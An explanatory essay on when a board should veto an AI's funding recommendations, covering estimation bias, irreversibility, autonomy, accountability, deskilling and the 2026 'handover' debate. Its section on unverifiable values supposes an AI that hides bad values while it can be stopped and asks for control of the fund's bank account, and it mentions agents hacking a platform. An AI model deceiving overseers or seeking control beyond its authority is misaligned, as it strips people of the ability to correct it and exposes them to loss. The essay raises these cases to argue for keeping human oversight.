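An AI that compares many options will tend to pick one that it overrates, because every estimate contains some error and the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated (Smith and Winkler, 2006, *The Optimizer's Curse*).

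If three options are equally good and their estimates have unrelated random errors, the highest estimate will be too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of the typical size of the errors). With 30 options, the excess is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

An overrated option may still be the best one. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, choosing the highest estimate picks the best option 73 percent of the time, although the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this average from the 0.22 given in the original article.

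Their remedy is to move each estimate toward the typical value for options of its kind, and to move less certain estimates further. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a similar adjustment for experiments that people select for their good results. Suppose the AI chose the fund's malaria program from 30 candidates. If such programs typically save 1,000 lives for $10 million, and they differ about as much as the estimates err, the board should lower the estimate of 2,000 lives to 1,500, halfway to the typical figure. Even after this large correction, the comparison of 1,500 lives against four favors malaria prevention.

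The curse matters more when the winner leads narrowly and its estimate is much less certain than its rivals'. The curse may also affect moral weights. Suppose an AI slightly undervalues promises. If it compares only two budgets, neither may involve a promise, but if it searches 10,000 for the highest score, it is likely to find one that gains a little by breaking several promises. An extreme recommendation from a wide search therefore calls for a higher e than a routine one, even when the same AI makes both.

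### Irreversible harm and pausing to investigate

People can undo some mistakes but not others. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that a country could clear for farming. The country can't bring the forest back once it's cleared, but if it waits, it may learn how valuable the forest is and can still clear it later. Economists call the value of waiting for this information quasi-option value, an idea that Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, introduced in 1974.

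Following a wrong recommendation does more harm when the step is irreversible. Blocking a right one may do less harm, because the veto only postpones the step. In the first example, a veto is justified only if following a wrong recommendation does at least 4.75 times as much harm as blocking a right one. If the losses are 20 and 10, the ratio is 2, and the person should not veto. But if she can block the recommendation for a year, learn whether it was right, and lose only 2 by the delay, the ratio is 10 and she should wait.

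Waiting doesn't help if there is nothing to learn, and it can also do irreversible harm. The OECD points out that while governments wait for better science on global warming, the warming continues. If the fund waits a year, the five children may die, and so may people whom malaria prevention would have saved. Both options involve irreversible deaths, so irreversibility alone doesn't favor either. The benefit of waiting may also be modest. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that this benefit mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

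A short investigation is often better than either following the AI or vetoing its recommendation. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how Pauker and Kassirer's method includes this option. When a further test is available, a doctor has two thresholds instead of one. She treats if disease is very likely, does nothing if it is very unlikely, and orders the test in between.

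Suppose an investigation counts as a loss of 1 on the table's scale and leads the reviewer to reject 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones. If she can't investigate, she should veto whenever the chance that the AI is wrong is above 33 percent. If she can, she should follow the AI when that chance is below 12 percent, investigate when it is between 12 and 62 percent, and veto only when it is higher.

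When each of the jumpy reviewer's objections was a veto, her policy was worth 3.2, less than always following the AI. If her objections only start an investigation, the policy is worth 5.6, as much as the careful reviewer's vetoes. An organization that doesn't know how reliable its people's objections are can therefore let them call for a pause to investigate more freely than it lets them veto. The fund's investigation might include searching its files for promises and asking the AI again in different words.

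### Putting the fund into the formula

Nobody can measure e, h or f directly for value judgments, because that would require knowing which recommendations were wrong. Guesses are a poor substitute. With h at 0.8 and f at 0.2, the chance that an objection is correct is 4 percent if e is 0.01 and 63 percent if e is 0.3, and thoughtful people could defend either value of e. The board can use the formula to see what a decision to veto depends on, but not to determine whether to veto.

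The board can roughly estimate p from the fund's record of revisited disputes, without the other three numbers. If the board eventually agreed with the AI in 28 of 40 disputes, p would be about 30 percent for similar objections.

The formula also shows what the members would have to believe to justify choosing the drug. If the fund has no special duty to the five children, choosing the drug loses 1,996 lives. If it has one, the members must decide how many lives the duty outweighs. They should choose the drug only if that number, multiplied by the chance that the duty exists, is more than 1,996. If that chance is 30 percent, the duty would have to outweigh about 6,700 lives, and if it is 17 percent, about 11,500. A member who thinks the duty barely outweighs 2,000 lives should vote for malaria prevention unless she is almost certain that the duty exists.

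The same calculation can justify a veto too easily. A member who says the duty outweighs a million lives would have to veto even if she thought the duty had only a 1 percent chance of existing. The members therefore have to defend the duty's weight as well as its existence. A member who thinks no number of lives could express that weight can't use the calculation and needs a different argument.

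## Are there reasons to keep a veto even when the AI is probably right?

Suppose the board members calculate that the AI is almost certainly right and vote for malaria prevention. They might still refuse to let the AI send out the money without a vote next time. This is consistent, because a reason to keep a veto need not be a reason to use it. A railway can have good reason to fit emergency brakes even if most passengers who pull one are making a mistake.

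Using a veto harms people whenever the AI was right. If the board blocked the malaria program just to show that people are in charge, 2,000 people would die. Merely keeping a veto does less harm, but still some, because people who have one sometimes use it badly. If they misused it often enough, it might have to be taken away, just as a railway would have to put the emergency brake out of reach if passengers pulled it in every tunnel.

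### The right to settle one's own ends

A patient's right to refuse an operation means the surgeon must respect her refusal, but it doesn't give her a reason to refuse. Autonomy usually works this way, and other people must respect a veto even when using it is foolish.

Some choices have no best option. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a choice hard if the options are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. She says such options are "on a par". Suppose you can't decide between becoming a physician and becoming an architect. If the two careers were exactly equal for you, an extra $500 a year for architects should settle it. It probably wouldn't, so the careers aren't equal, although you may be sure that neither is better.

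Chang thinks it is wrong to settle a hard choice by flipping a coin, and wants machines to recognize such choices so that people can have a say in them. If you face a hard choice between medicine and architecture and a career app recommends medicine, you don't reject a better answer by choosing architecture. Autonomy can therefore justify a veto in a single case, but only because the AI was wrong to treat one option as better. Chang doesn't want to ban machines from deciding for us, and doubts that anyone could enforce a ban. She points out that algorithms already decide what news we read and whether we qualify for a mortgage.

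The fund might face a hard choice between preventing 200 deaths and restoring the sight of 10,000 people. The claim that saving four lives and saving 2,000 are on a par is much less plausible, because options on a par must be roughly comparable in overall value. Feeling torn isn't enough to show that these are, since the board might feel just as torn if the drug would save only one child.

The board also differs from a patient, who chooses goals for their own life, because it spends donors' money on decisions that affect other people's lives. If autonomy matters here, the wishes of people who might get malaria matter too.

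Autonomy is a stronger reason to keep a veto than to use it against a good decision. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start interfering at any time. People living under a wise AI they couldn't remove would be in a similar position. Even if every decision so far had been good, they would have reason to complain about their lack of power, but vetoing a good decision wouldn't fix that.

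### Answering to the people affected

If the fund turns down the drug, the five families can ask the board members why. The members can give reasons, and if the reasons are bad, donors can complain and the members can lose their seats. The families can ask the AI too, but it can't lose a seat on the board, and the people who built it may know nothing about the decision.

Accountability therefore requires someone who had the power to decide otherwise, whether or not they used it. The board is as answerable for following the AI as for overruling it, and after a veto it would owe an explanation to people in the malaria districts too.

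Accountability can justify a single veto when nobody at the fund can explain a recommendation. Suppose the AI recommends one clinic over another and gives only their scores, 8.7 and 8.2. The board could reasonably refuse to act until it had a reason to give the losing clinic's patients. In the malaria case the reason is easy to state, even though the five families may reject it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a standing power of this sort for "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding, overriding or reversing an output or stopping the system. The article also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but it doesn't specify when an overseer should override. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026,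 but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. A private charity's choice between two grants would probably fall outside the requirement.

Green, whose review found people to be unreliable overseers, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. An agency may adopt a flawed algorithm because it assumes staff will catch the mistakes. When they don't, the agency and the developer can blame the employee who approved the output. If she has to review 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, so she is formally responsible for decisions she barely had time to read. Green would require the agency to show in advance that it should be using the algorithm and that its staff can oversee it effectively.

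His criticism means that a formal veto provides little accountability unless the person who holds it has enough time and information to use it and won't be punished for doing so. It doesn't show that nobody should have a veto.

### Keeping moral skill

People who stop making moral judgments may get worse at them. There is some evidence that this happens with other skills. In 2025, researchers in Poland reported that doctors who had grown used to AI help with colonoscopies found precancerous growths in about 22 percent of the examinations they did without it, compared with 28 percent before the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so something else may have changed as well, and finding a growth isn't a moral judgment. But moral judgment probably needs practice too, and the board may have to rely on its own if the AI breaks down or somebody tampers with it.

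However, people can practice judgment without using the veto, just as pilots practice engine failures in a simulator. The fund's members can write down their own verdicts before they see the AI's, argue about old cases, or decide some small grants without help. Vetoing the malaria program just to stay in practice would needlessly put the people it serves at risk.

The loss of skill is a reason to let people keep the power to veto, though not a reason to use it in any particular case. People who can't affect a decision have little reason to think hard about it. But practice may not be enough to make them skilled, as it wasn't for Goldberg's psychologists.

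### Values that nobody can verify

An AI can give excellent advice without having good values. Suppose the board thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its AI has bad values and will hide them for as long as people can stop it. Such an AI would recommend malaria prevention today, just as a well-meaning one would, so even a thousand good recommendations would leave the chance at 5 percent.

This gives the board no reason to veto malaria prevention, because the board can check the program's costs and results, and the program would save lives whatever the AI's motives were. But the board has a reason to veto a recommendation that would take away its veto.

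Suppose the AI estimates that 40 people die each year because waiting for the board's approval delays each grant by three weeks, and it recommends that the board give it control of the bank account. The board might accept this estimate. But if the AI has bad values, it could take the whole $10 million, which would otherwise save 2,000 lives. If the chance of this is 5 percent, the expected loss is 100 lives, so the board should refuse. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is only 20 lives, and the argument for refusing is much weaker. The board could also compromise, for example by letting the AI pay out small grants by itself.

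AI companies give similar reasons for keeping people in control. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to use its own ethical judgment, but to give higher priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may disagree with people about what is right, say so, and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not lie or use sabotage to resist correction. Anthropic's reason is that its imperfect training could give a model mistaken values without anyone, including the model, noticing.

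Microsoft's draft code for its own models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Rules like this protect the power to veto, but people may not use it well. A person who stops Claude from doing something good still does harm.

A company's rules also describe how it wants its models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links current fears of losing control to a series of incidents that summer, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

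### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about whether humanity should one day give up its veto. Critics call giving it up "handover" and its supporters "handoverists". In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the main force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

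Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on November 25 that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Anthropic has not stated this as its position, and its spokesperson told her that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

In February, Amodei told the New York Times that we want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give people orders. In an essay that year, he also described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward.

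Amodei replied to Mills's report the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared government by AI to autocracy, which, according to Castro, he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. He also accepted that limits may be needed on how independently AI builds its successors.

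Amodei's February remark about safety-critical cases is consistent with this distinction if he meant tasks like driving. The economy he described is harder to reconcile with it, because deciding what to reward in people is close to governing them. But he raised that economy only as a possibility, and suggested that the AI's choices could derive from human values.

Amodei's denial that he supports handover didn't satisfy all his critics. The Straits Times noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with every public statement of Amodei's that he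 knew of.

Rival executives had already taken the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that we shouldn't accept a "handover" of society. Amodei replied that some AI leaders repeat slogans about human control while building much the same products as everyone else, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans. Anthropic's competitors have a commercial reason to make it look extreme, and Anthropic has one to deny that it is, so the arguments deserve more attention than the motives.

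Supporters of handing more decisions to AI often cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once records show that the cars are safer than human drivers. This is a good argument about driving, because crashes can be counted to compare the two. But the passenger still chooses where to go, and there is no similar way to measure whether an AI would choose better.

The essayist Scott Alexander defends handover more directly. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes his view that if we built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the values we intended, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. If such an AI would end wars and cure diseases that we can't, every year that people insisted on deciding for themselves would have victims, as with the board's veto but on a much larger scale.

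Teslo doubts that we could ever establish that an AI was so benevolent, and asks when most of humanity would have consented to its rule. A reliable way to verify an AI's values would remove her first objection but not her second. Handover also differs from ordinary deference because it may be irreversible. If the fund regrets following the AI's advice on malaria, it can ignore the AI next year, but people who had handed over their future might have no way to take it back.

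On November 30 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the company's leaders argue we might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond our understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it, and want other companies to promise the same.

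Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know handover is unwanted but have no workable alternative except not building superintelligence. Competition makes his worry plausible. A charity that reviews every grant may lose donors to one that lets its AI pay out within minutes, and a company or army that waits for human approval may fall behind a rival that doesn't. People could then gradually lose their veto without anyone having decided to give it up.
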